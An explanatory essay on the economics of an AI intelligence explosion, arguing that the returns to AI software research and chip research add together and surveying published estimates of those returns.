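# Whether hardware and software feedback loops together exceed the threshold for an intelligence explosion

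## Effective compute, research returns and the threshold

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress becomes extremely fast as a result. If AI can design better AI, each improvement adds to the workforce looking for the next one. That workforce can improve both AI software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data, and the chips that the software runs on. Each creates a feedback loop, but further improvements get harder to find as the easy discoveries run out. Economists express the balance between this feedback and the rising difficulty as a single number, the returns to research. A loop sustains acceleration only if its returns exceed 1. The question is whether two loops with returns below 1 can exceed that threshold together.

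In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a rough calculation of whether AI's contribution to AI algorithms could sustain acceleration. They concluded that it was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be strengthening. Their calculation left out improvements in chips. If software and chip returns add, as Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) proposes, a result like this does not rule out an intelligence explosion. For example, software returns of 0.7 and chip returns of 0.5 would each be too low alone, but their sum of 1.2 would be enough.

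Forethought, a research organisation, very roughly estimated a 50% chance that software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for chip research alone, and 75% for the two together, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Adding software to chip research raises the estimate by only 10 percentage points because Forethought already thinks chip research is probably strong enough by itself. The addition matters much more for anyone who doubts that.

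### Effective compute

The loops can combine because they feed the same quantity. Effective compute is the quantity of computing hardware multiplied by its quality and by the efficiency of the software that runs on it:

effective compute = quantity of hardware × chip quality × software efficiency

Chip quality here means computation per dollar, and chip quantity means the dollar value of the chips in use. Cunningham and colleagues define software efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. They use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as one reference point. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

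The source of an improvement hardly matters to the size of the AI workforce, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an AI company owns $1 billion of chips, each dollar buys 20 billion operations per second, and one AI researcher needs 2,000 trillion operations per second to work at a human pace. The company can then run 10,000 AI researchers.

- If the same money buys chips that are twice as good, the company can run 20,000.
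- If the chips stay the same and the software becomes twice as efficient, each researcher needs only 1,000 trillion operations per second, and the company can again run 20,000.
- If both happen, it can run 40,000.

A head count understates the gain in one respect. A company can also spend extra effective compute on training a more capable model, so it gets better researchers as well as more of them.

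Treating chips and software as equivalent is an approximation. It assumes that algorithms and hardware affect capability only through their product, so that doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption but cite contrary evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who estimated that algorithms for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Some algorithmic advances therefore mainly help those who have a lot of hardware. Part of what looks like software progress may come from having more chips, which would make the two loops less separate than the formula implies.

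### The software, hardware and chip production loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the loops according to what AI improves.

In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering now done by the technical staff of the leading AI companies. Better algorithms and data let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then work on improving the algorithms and data.

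In the hardware loop, which Forethought calls the chip technology loop, AI does research at NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. This research leads to better chips from the same number of factories. Those chips supply more AI labour, some of which goes back into chip research.

The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots do the physical labour of mining raw materials and building and running the factories, and some of the new chips go into designing better robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output roughly keeps pace with input unless raw materials become scarce, and any improvement in the robots raises output further. The software and hardware loops have no similar minimum return, because both depend on finding new ideas. The problem of two weak loops therefore arises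 mainly for them, and the rest of the argument leaves out growth in the number of factories.

Forethought uses the term "AI-technology explosion" for one that needs both software and chip research but no robot-built factories, and considers the case under-analysed. It expects software to come first because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice. The software loop also has shorter time lags.

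### Good's argument and the step it skipped

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument establishes a feedback loop, but an explosion is certain only if designers improve faster than design gets harder, and Good did not discuss that difficulty. He came closest when he guessed that if a machine with ordinary human intellect could be built, it could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the money. This leaves open whether the next step would be harder. Cunningham and colleagues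 raise the same objection, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop.

A feedback loop can run without accelerating, as an arithmetic example from Forethought shows. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is added to the input. The input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once the input has reached 400, it needs 4 new units to keep growing at 1%, so output must have doubled to 40. If output has quadrupled to 80, growth rises to 2%. If output has risen only to 30, growth falls to 0.75%, even though the loop is still running and both input and output are larger than before.

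### The idea production function

To apply this to research, economists use an equation for how effort turns into ideas. Cunningham and colleagues take theirs from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. With R for research input, it reads:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as software efficiency or chip quality, and dA/dt is how much A improves per unit of time. R is the amount of research under way at a given time, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

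The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the team doubles the pace, but at λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work or divide it badly.

The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of the technology:

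growth rate = R^λ / A^β

If β were zero, a team of constant size would produce the same percentage improvement every year. At β = 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate the same team can achieve, and at β = 2 it cuts that rate to a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that put β well above zero. Steady progress in those industries has required more and more research.

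The returns to research follow from the two exponents. Suppose R doubles. The top of the fraction rises by a factor of 2^λ, and the technology grows faster for a while. As A rises, so does the bottom of the fraction, and growth is back at its old rate once A^β has also risen by 2^λ. At that point A itself has risen by 2^(λ/β), which is to say that it has doubled λ/β times. Hence:

r = λ/β

When research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative research doubles as often as current effort does. So r is also the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. For example, r is 1 if doubling the research doubles the technology, and 2 if it quadruples the technology. Estimates of r are much less certain than its definition. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay that uses this measure, warns that work on software returns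 has so far relied on flawed data and models.

### The threshold for a single loop

While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. AI researchers change this. On a fixed stock of chips, a doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Writing R = c × A, where c is a constant, and putting this into the growth rate gives:

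growth rate = c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of the technology now enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easy discoveries, which divides it by 2^β. As the technology improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, growth speeds up exactly when r exceeds 1. The same derivation works for the hardware loop once the better chips have replaced the old ones, with A as chip quality and software efficiency held constant.

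Cunningham and colleagues state the threshold differently, asking whether a 1% improvement in the technology raises the flow of discoveries by more than 1%. In the equation above, the flow rises by 1−β+λ percent, with 1−β coming from the direct effect and λ from the larger workforce. This exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the two tests are equivalent.

Both tests depend on the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to effective compute. If doubling software efficiency raised research effort by only 41% (half a doubling on a log scale), r would have to exceed 2 for growth to speed up.

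The table shows successive doublings of a technology for three values of r, with λ = 1, full proportionality and a first doubling time of 12 months.

| r | β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 174 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

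Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, a factor of about 1.35 at r = 0.7 and about 0.79 at r = 1.5. The rows differ little at first, but the tenth doubling takes more than 14 years at r = 0.7 and about six weeks at r = 1.5.

The value of r determines whether the doublings get shorter, but not by how much, so two research fields with the same r can accelerate at quite different rates. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.33, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last.

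### Speed-ups, acceleration and explosive growth

Feedback loops are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design computers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that arguably most technologies feed back into their own development in some way. The claim that AI now helps to improve AI is therefore compatible with every row of the table.

A one-off speed-up is also compatible with every row. Suppose software efficiency had been doubling once a year, and AI then took over the research with ten times the effective workforce. With λ = 1, the first doubling would take 1.2 months, whatever the value of r. At r = 0.7, each doubling would then take about 35% longer than the last, and after nearly eight of them a doubling would again take a year. By then, a little over two and a half years in, the software would be more than 200 times as efficient, compared with about six times at the old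 pace. So a loop well below the threshold can still produce a very large jump in efficiency, but it cannot keep raising the growth rate without outside help.

Sustained acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising without further outside inputs, such as human researchers or purchased chips. Forethought gives human population as a historical example. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, so the food supply grew faster than the population. The population was about 200 million at the start of the common era, and its next five doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

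In the bottom row of the table, each doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 58 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of explosive growth, in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Forethought uses it more loosely, for a feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast. The difference hardly matters as long as r stays constant, because in this model any constant r above 1 leads to infinite capability in finite time.

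Returns shrink as a technology nears its physical limits, so r would not stay constant. Once r drops below 1, the acceleration ends, which is why Forethought treats accelerating growth as the early part of an S-shaped curve. The effect of this limit depends on how late the drop comes. If r stayed at 1.5 for only ten doublings, the technology would still become about a thousand times better in 52 months.

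## Why the returns of the two loops add

A single loop with returns below 1 slows down because each doubling of cumulative research produces less than one doubling of the technology, and so less than one doubling of the AI workforce. Adding a second loop can bring the combined returns above 1. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, with returns of 0.6 in each field. When cumulative research doubles in both, software efficiency and chip quality each rise by 52%, or 0.6 doublings. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it rises 2.3-fold, or 1.2 doublings, and the AI workforce more than doubles.

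Adding the two loops' returns does not count any AI researcher twice, because hardware and software research each have their own researchers. A better algorithm or chip lets both fields run more of them, since using an idea in one field does not use it up for the other.

In 2025, Forethought wrote that to see whether a combination of loops accelerates, you "simply add up the r values". It credited a December 2024 talk by the economist Thomas Houlden on joint work with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026), a working paper by the same four economists, later provided the mathematics. It models an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others, and derives the condition under which growth becomes explosive.

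### From two growth rates to a sum

The simplest way to show that the returns add is to look for a steady path, on which software efficiency and chip quality each grow at a constant rate. On such a path, a technology with returns of r grows r times as fast as the research effort behind it.

The next step is to find how fast research effort grows when AI does only some of the work. In slides on an earlier version of their model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, write effective research labour in a field as:

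human labour^(1−f) × AI labour^f

Here f is the automation share, the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. If the number of humans stays the same and AI labour grows by 10%, research effort grows by about f times 10%. AI labour grows as fast as effective compute. With a fixed number of chips, that is the growth rate of software efficiency, g_S, plus the growth rate of chip quality, g_H. So on a steady path:

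g_S = f_S × r_S × (g_S + g_H)

g_H = f_H × r_H × (g_S + g_H)

Adding the two lines, and writing G for the growth rate of effective compute, gives:

G = (f_S r_S + f_H r_H) × G

Steady growth is possible only if the bracket equals exactly 1. If the bracket is 0.8, effective compute growing at 10% a year generates only enough research to sustain 8%, so growth falls. If it is 1.2, the same 10% generates enough for 12%. No steady path exists above 1, and growth keeps speeding up. The condition for sustained acceleration is therefore:

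f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1

The full condition in Davidson et al. also includes terms for automation in the rest of the economy, and these can only make the threshold easier to cross.

Real progress is uneven, and software might race ahead for some years while chips lag. The sum still decides the outcome in that case. Write a for f_S r_S and b for f_H r_H. The growth equation for a single technology then implies:

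proportional change in g_S per year = β_S × (a × G − g_S)

proportional change in g_H per year = β_H × (b × G − g_H)

Dividing each line by its β and adding the results gives (a + b − 1) × G, so a weighted average of the two growth rates rises when a + b exceeds 1 and falls when it is less than 1. Even while that average rises, software's own growth rate may fall for a while if software has been growing unusually fast.

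The quantity to add for each loop is λ/β, not λ alone, because β accounts for how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.6 in both fields, but software improvements quickly become harder to find (β = 2), while chip improvements become harder to find slowly (β = 0.75). The returns are then 0.3 for software and 0.8 for chips, and their sum of 1.1 is above the threshold even though the software loop is weak.

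### Round trips between software and chips

Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth works for any number of technologies. It uses a grid with a row and a column for each technology. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% improvement in one technology raises the flow of discoveries in another, or in itself. The grid's spectral radius, which here is its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement after all the cross-effects. Growth becomes explosive if the spectral radius exceeds 1.

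For two fully automated fields with λ = 0.6 and β = 1, every entry in the grid is 0.6. A 1% improvement in both software and chips raises the flow of discoveries in each field by 0.6% + 0.6% = 1.2%, so the spectral radius is 1.2, which is the sum of the two returns.

The agreement holds more generally, and following a gain from one field to the other and back shows why. If chips improve steadily, the first steady-path equation rearranges to:

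g_S = [a / (1 − a)] × g_H

So software grows a/(1−a) times as fast as chips. By the same reasoning, steady software progress makes chips improve b/(1−b) times as fast as software. A round trip multiplies a gain by the product of the two factors, and the pair of loops sustains itself if this product exceeds 1:

[a / (1 − a)] × [b / (1 − b)] > 1

With a and b both below 1, this is the same as ab > (1 − a)(1 − b). The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − a − b + ab. Cancelling ab from both sides leaves a + b > 1.

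| a | b | Sum | Round-trip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.33 |

Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for such problems. They draw an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects and label it with an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strength of the whole system is the sum of its loops' strengths. For the software loop alone, this rule gives the familiar threshold that f × r must exceed 1.

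Chip quality is a second quantity that builds up over time. When a model has several such quantities, Cunningham and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of the grid. In their model with economic feedback, that condition can also be rearranged into a sum of separate channels that must exceed 1. Because the links within a loop multiply, halving any one of them halves the loop's return. For example, a field with excellent returns to research contributes little if AI performs few of its tasks.

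### Two loops at 0.6

Coupling has a clear effect over ten years. In this example, λ = 0.6 and β = 1 in both fields, AI does all the research, and both technologies start at a growth rate of 0.5 a year (a doubling about every 17 months). In the "alone" columns, the other technology does not improve. Levels are multiples of the starting level.

| Year | Growth, alone | Level, alone | Growth, coupled | Level of each, coupled |
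|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 11 | 2.50 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 13 | 5.00 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 16 | infinite | infinite |

When each loop runs alone, its technology's growth rate is proportional to A^(0.6−1), or A^(−0.4). The inverse of the growth rate rises by 0.4 each year, from 2 to 6 after ten years, so the growth rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. When the loops are coupled, the workforce in each field depends on both technologies. Because the two technologies rise together, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.6+0.6−1), or A^0.2. Its inverse falls by 0.2 each year, from 2 to zero at year ten, when growth becomes infinite in the equations.

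The explosion takes much longer when the sum is only slightly above 1. With λ = 0.51 in both fields, the sum is 1.02 and the equations take 100 years to reach infinity from the same start. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly warn in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that output may take many decades to diverge when feedback is close to the threshold.

### What two weak loops do below the threshold

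A loop below the threshold still multiplies growth from outside it. Suppose AI does all the software research and computing hardware grows steadily because companies keep buying chips. Software then grows at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of hardware, by the same algebra as in the round trip. This factor is 1.5 at r = 0.6, 4 at r = 0.8 and 9 at r = 0.9.

The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite from the research group Epoch AI. If that growth continued and r were 0.6, software efficiency would eventually double about every 4.7 months. But if purchases stopped adding to the stock of hardware, software growth would fade too.

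When both loops run and the number of chips grows at a rate q, the growth rate of effective compute settles at q/(1 − a − b). If a and b are both 0.4, either loop alone would raise growth from q to 1.67q, while the two together would raise it to 5q. The two loops can therefore speed up growth a great deal even if a + b stays below 1.

Small errors in the estimates therefore matter more near the threshold. Raising the sum from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the multiplier from 1.67 to 2, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the multiplier from about 7 to 20. It might be hard to tell a sum of 0.95 from one of 1.05 for some time, since both would look like very fast progress while companies keep adding chips.

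### Do both loops raise the same stock?

The adding rule has four main premises: both loops raise one shared stock of effective compute, AI labour in both fields rises in proportion to that stock, returns stay constant, and each field keeps a constant share of compute.

A chip advance that helps only graphics breaks the first of these. Suppose a chip firm doubles the number of video game frames that a dollar of hardware can draw, while the cost of running AI on that hardware stays the same. The same budget still runs the same number of AI researchers, so the advance adds nothing to the feedback. An estimate of chip returns based on transistor counts or graphics performance could therefore be too high for this purpose.

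Other chip advances deserve more than their face value, because they also let a company train a more capable model. A weight on the hardware term, written σ (sigma), can cover both cases:

f_S r_S + σ f_H r_H > 1

The weight is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in chip quality raises the supply of AI research labour. It is 0 for the graphics-only advance, 1 for an advance that only lets a company run more copies, and more than 1 if the company also gets better researchers. The slides by Davidson and colleagues contain the same idea in general form, where technologies with different exponents combine and each contributes its exponent times its returns.

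Forethought roughly estimates σ at about 2. Davidson estimates that doubling the computation used for training doubles the research output per unit of running computation one to two times, and Forethought uses the lower figure. Doubling chip quality therefore doubles both the amount of computation and the research output of each unit. With software returns of 0.4 and chip returns of 0.35, both fully automated, the plain sum is 0.75, but weighting the chip returns by σ raises it to 1.1.

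Some published figures for chip returns already include this effect, so applying σ to them would count it twice. The software term needs no weight, because Forethought measures each software improvement as an equally useful gain in running efficiency.

The value of 2 depends on extra training computation producing better researchers. Forethought points out that if extra compute does not produce more intelligence, both the chip technology and chip production loops are weaker, and that if extra intelligence does not help with research, every loop is weaker. Estimates for the two fields are therefore correlated. Someone who learns that software returns are low should also become somewhat more pessimistic about chips, and less confident that the hardware loop will make up for a weak software loop.

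### Does AI labour rise in proportion?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that the second premise is most plausible when progress means cheaper copies of the same AI, so that the number of automated researchers rises in step with efficiency. Computer scientists applied the same argument to hardware decades ago. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors per chip.

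More copies of an AI cannot always substitute for a better one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Whether growth accelerates depends on the weaker of the two returns, so a strong return on one cannot compensate for a weak return on the other.

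This seems to limit the adding rule without overturning it. Tadepalli holds physical compute fixed, but physical compute multiplies efficiency in the model, so improving chips would add to the efficiency side in the usual way. It would help the capability side only if companies also used the better chips to train more capable models. A single weight σ doesn't capture this difference, since it treats more copies and better copies as interchangeable. In Tadepalli's simulations, the side that better chips most clearly help, efficiency, was the weaker one 80% of the time.

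Ord reads the efficiency-only model more optimistically, as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent. That reading fits a model in which AI already does research as well as humans, but Tadepalli is concerned with the period before then.

Even abundant AI labour may not raise research effort in proportion if research also needs another input, such as compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers this input.

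### Do returns stay constant?

Constant returns make the flow of discoveries a fixed power of the technology, which economists call a power law. Ord shows that reaching infinity at a finite date is a feature of this equation and not of accelerating growth in general. The counterexample is:

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the growth rate is log A, so it doubles every time A is squared. Growth speeds up forever and A eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date. The feedback starts above the threshold of 1 and falls towards it without ever reaching it. So a sum of returns above 1 today is good evidence that growth will speed up for now, but weaker evidence about how far the acceleration will go.

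Returns could also start above the threshold and later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation in that step, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can improve by at most a factor of two. Returns measured during a growth spurt might well exceed 1, and a forecaster who included them in the sum would greatly overestimate later progress.

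At a conference in 2025, Paul Luk of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked how stable returns would be in future (Luk 2025, *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*). For chips, the past is mildly reassuring, because Davidson and colleagues found no sign that improvements had been getting harder to find at an increasing rate over the history of Moore's law. The slides include no similar check for AI software.

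### Does each field keep its share of compute?

How companies divide AI labour between the two fields affects the speed of progress but not the threshold, as long as the division stays the same. If software gets 90% of the AI researchers and chips get 10%, chip research starts slowly, but both groups still double when effective compute doubles, and only this proportional growth enters the sum. Davidson and colleagues mostly treat the division as fixed. They note that the best division is constant when technologies combine by multiplication, but acknowledge that their model leaves out decisions made separately by many firms.

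A steady drift in how AI labour is divided between the two fields can lower the sum. Suppose the chip field's share halves every time effective compute quadruples, perhaps because chip firms would rather sell their computing power than use it. The chip workforce then only doubles when it would otherwise have quadrupled, so the field contributes half as much to the sum. With returns of 0.6 in each field, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Giving the freed compute to software would not restore it, because software's share cannot rise above 100%, so software would get only a one-off boost.

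Spending on chips also must not fall. If chips become twice as good and companies spend half as much on them, the AI workforce does not grow. Better designs also do not improve existing chips. Davidson and colleagues simplify by assuming that all hardware wears out each period, so everyone always uses the latest chips.

### What if AI companies and chip firms do not share their gains?

Adding the returns assumes that one organisation does both software and chip research. But an AI company could keep its best models from chip designers, and a chip firm could sell its best chips to someone else. If neither benefited from the other's progress, there would be two separate loops, and each would need returns above 1 to cross the threshold.

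In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) studies networks of research organisations that share some of their gains. Each organisation has a reproduction number, which compares how strongly an improvement feeds back into further research with how quickly progress gets harder. If the number is below 1, the effects of an improvement fade over successive development cycles. Burtsev proves that the network's reproduction number can be above 1 even when every organisation's is below 1, because an advance in one organisation improves another's tools and some of the benefit later returns to the first.

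Burtsev illustrates this with simulated networks of laboratories or blocs of countries. AI took 6.1 years to go from an assumed level of general human-like competence to an assumed superhuman level when the leading laboratory was exactly at the threshold but exchanged little with its rivals. It took 2.8 years in an open network where every member was below the threshold but shared a lot, despite 20% less research effort. Burtsev chose the numbers to show the mechanism, so the gap between the two cases is not a forecast.

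The same mathematics applies to the software and chip fields as to the laboratories. With full sharing, the network's reproduction number is a + b. With partial sharing, suppose each field gets a fraction s of the boost it would get from the other's advances under full sharing. If a and b are both 0.6, the reproduction number is 0.6 × (1 + s), so the pair crosses the threshold of 1 only if s exceeds two-thirds. At half sharing, the reproduction number is 0.9.

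The sharing also has to go both ways. An AI company that buys ever better chips but never lets chip designers use its models still gets faster software progress, by the factor r/(1−r). But its software gains do not speed up the next generation of chips, so two loops with returns of 0.6 each stay below the threshold.

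## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Published estimates of the returns to AI software research run from about 0.4 to 3.6, and most of the central estimates lie between 1 and 2. If AI did all the research on both software and chips, software returns of 0.4 would cross the threshold only if chip returns were above 0.6, while software returns of 1.2 would be enough on their own. Nearly all the estimates use data from years when AI companies were adding computing power very quickly, and adjusting for that can cut them by a factor of three.

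### A quick estimate from recent trends

On a steady growth path, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so estimating r requires only those two growth rates.

Ho and Whitfill report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that software efficiency in language models roughly triples each year, which is 1.6 doublings. They also report that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, which is 1.2 doublings. Dividing 1.6 by 1.2 gives returns of about 1.3.

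Ho and Whitfill give continuous growth rates of 1.1 for software and 0.85 for staff. A continuous rate of 1.1 means growth of 200% a year. Reading it as 110% and dividing it by the staff's simple annual growth of about 135% gives 0.8, which wrongly puts software below the threshold.

Even with the right units, the estimate is imprecise. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. With the same growth in staff, a doubling time of 5 months gives returns of 2.0, and one of 14 months gives 0.7. The efficiency and staffing trends also barely overlap in time, so dividing one by the other assumes that software progress continued at the same pace after 2023.

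### Chess, image recognition and other older fields

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated returns in several fields of software, only one of which resembles modern AI. Forethought lists their results:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints
- 1.4 for image recognition
- 3.5 for problem solvers

The image recognition figure measures how much less computation it takes to train a system to a given standard, while the others measure how much less computation it takes to run a program.

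Chess probably has the best data of the four. Chess programs play rated games, so their ratings show progress year by year, whereas Ho and Whitfill point out that for most of AI, researchers have only a single average growth rate. The estimated returns for chess are below 1, which counts slightly against a software explosion. But chess programs are very different from language models, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on this estimate.

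There may also be a selection effect, because people tend to study the history of fields that have progressed. Forethought cites a broad survey of algorithms, which found that, on large problems, close to half the families had gained almost no efficiency over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. If researchers worked hard on the families that did not improve, the returns to that work were close to zero. AI has so far been in the fast-improving group, but a new approach to AI might not be.

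### Counting papers

Ho and Whitfill's main estimates come from AI research itself. They compared existing estimates of efficiency growth in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models with the number of papers published in each field. They used the number of papers as a proxy for the number of researchers, which also accounts for some researchers being more productive than others.

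The three central estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values well below the threshold.

Averaged over the three fields, the estimate of λ is 1.40 and that of β is 1.01. A λ above 1 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to having too little data to estimate the two exponents separately with much accuracy. They hope that the ratio between the exponents is still usable.

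The ratio may still hold, but forecasting speed requires both exponents. Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated software research would become ten times faster in about 17 months, given these averages and no other bottlenecks. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed at 1.4, the same calculation would give about 44 months.

### Counting staff and compute

Papers leave out most of what happens inside an AI company, where people spend much of their time training models. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, in which research input depends on both OpenAI's staff and its compute.

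Ho and Whitfill combine research labor and compute by weighting each by its share of research spending, reasoning that a company spends more on an input that adds more to its research. If compute takes two-thirds of the budget, 1% more compute should raise research effort by about two-thirds of 1%. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a compute share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity, and covers a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use 67%.

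OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.9 doublings. The weighted average of compute and staff is then 1.66 doublings a year, against 1.59 for software:

r = 1.59 / 1.66 = 0.96

Adding compute to the inputs therefore lowers the quick estimate from 1.3 to just under 1, with no change in the assumed rate of software progress.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most recent estimate, in September 2026, and got almost the same result. They assume that software efficiency triples each year and that research inputs do too, since staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. These rough assumptions give returns of exactly 1. They also cite two estimates of software progress that cover more of model development than pretraining alone, at 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. With inputs still tripling, those would give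 returns of 1.1 and 2.1.

Their figure for inputs is just as uncertain, because AI companies now use a lot of compute to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had risen 100-fold in six months. There are no public data on what fraction of research spending goes to these assistants. If it averaged 5% over those six months, research inputs grew much faster than threefold a year, and an estimated return of 1.0 would fall to about 0.7 unless software progress sped up as well.

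Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that software is not yet sustaining its own acceleration also depends on the returns to AI software research. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from many benchmarks. With returns of 1, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues spread over 16 points of progress to estimate an actual gain of about 9% per point. If returns were 2.1, the required gain would be only about 7%, and the estimated gain would exceed it. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their speed-up, so the higher returns are more a reason to doubt the conclusion than to reverse it.

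### Including new capabilities

All of these estimates measure efficiency, but software research also produces systems that can do new things. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold a useful conversation. This was a large practical advance, but a measure of the compute needed to match GPT-3.5's performance would not reflect it. Forethought thinks that capability gains may have mattered more than efficiency gains, because most of AI's economic importance has come from new abilities.

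Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) tried to include capability gains in their estimate. By Forethought's account, this raised the estimate significantly, while limited compute for experiments and some other factors lowered it. Their final estimate was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's own review of the evidence gives 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited experiment compute. These figures rest on careful judgement, since nobody has directly measured how much a new capability adds to research.

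| Estimate | Field | Research input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Four older fields | Human research effort | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with capability gains | Researchers, adjusted for limited compute | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
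| Forethought review | AI software | Researchers, adjusted for limited compute | 0.5 to 2 |
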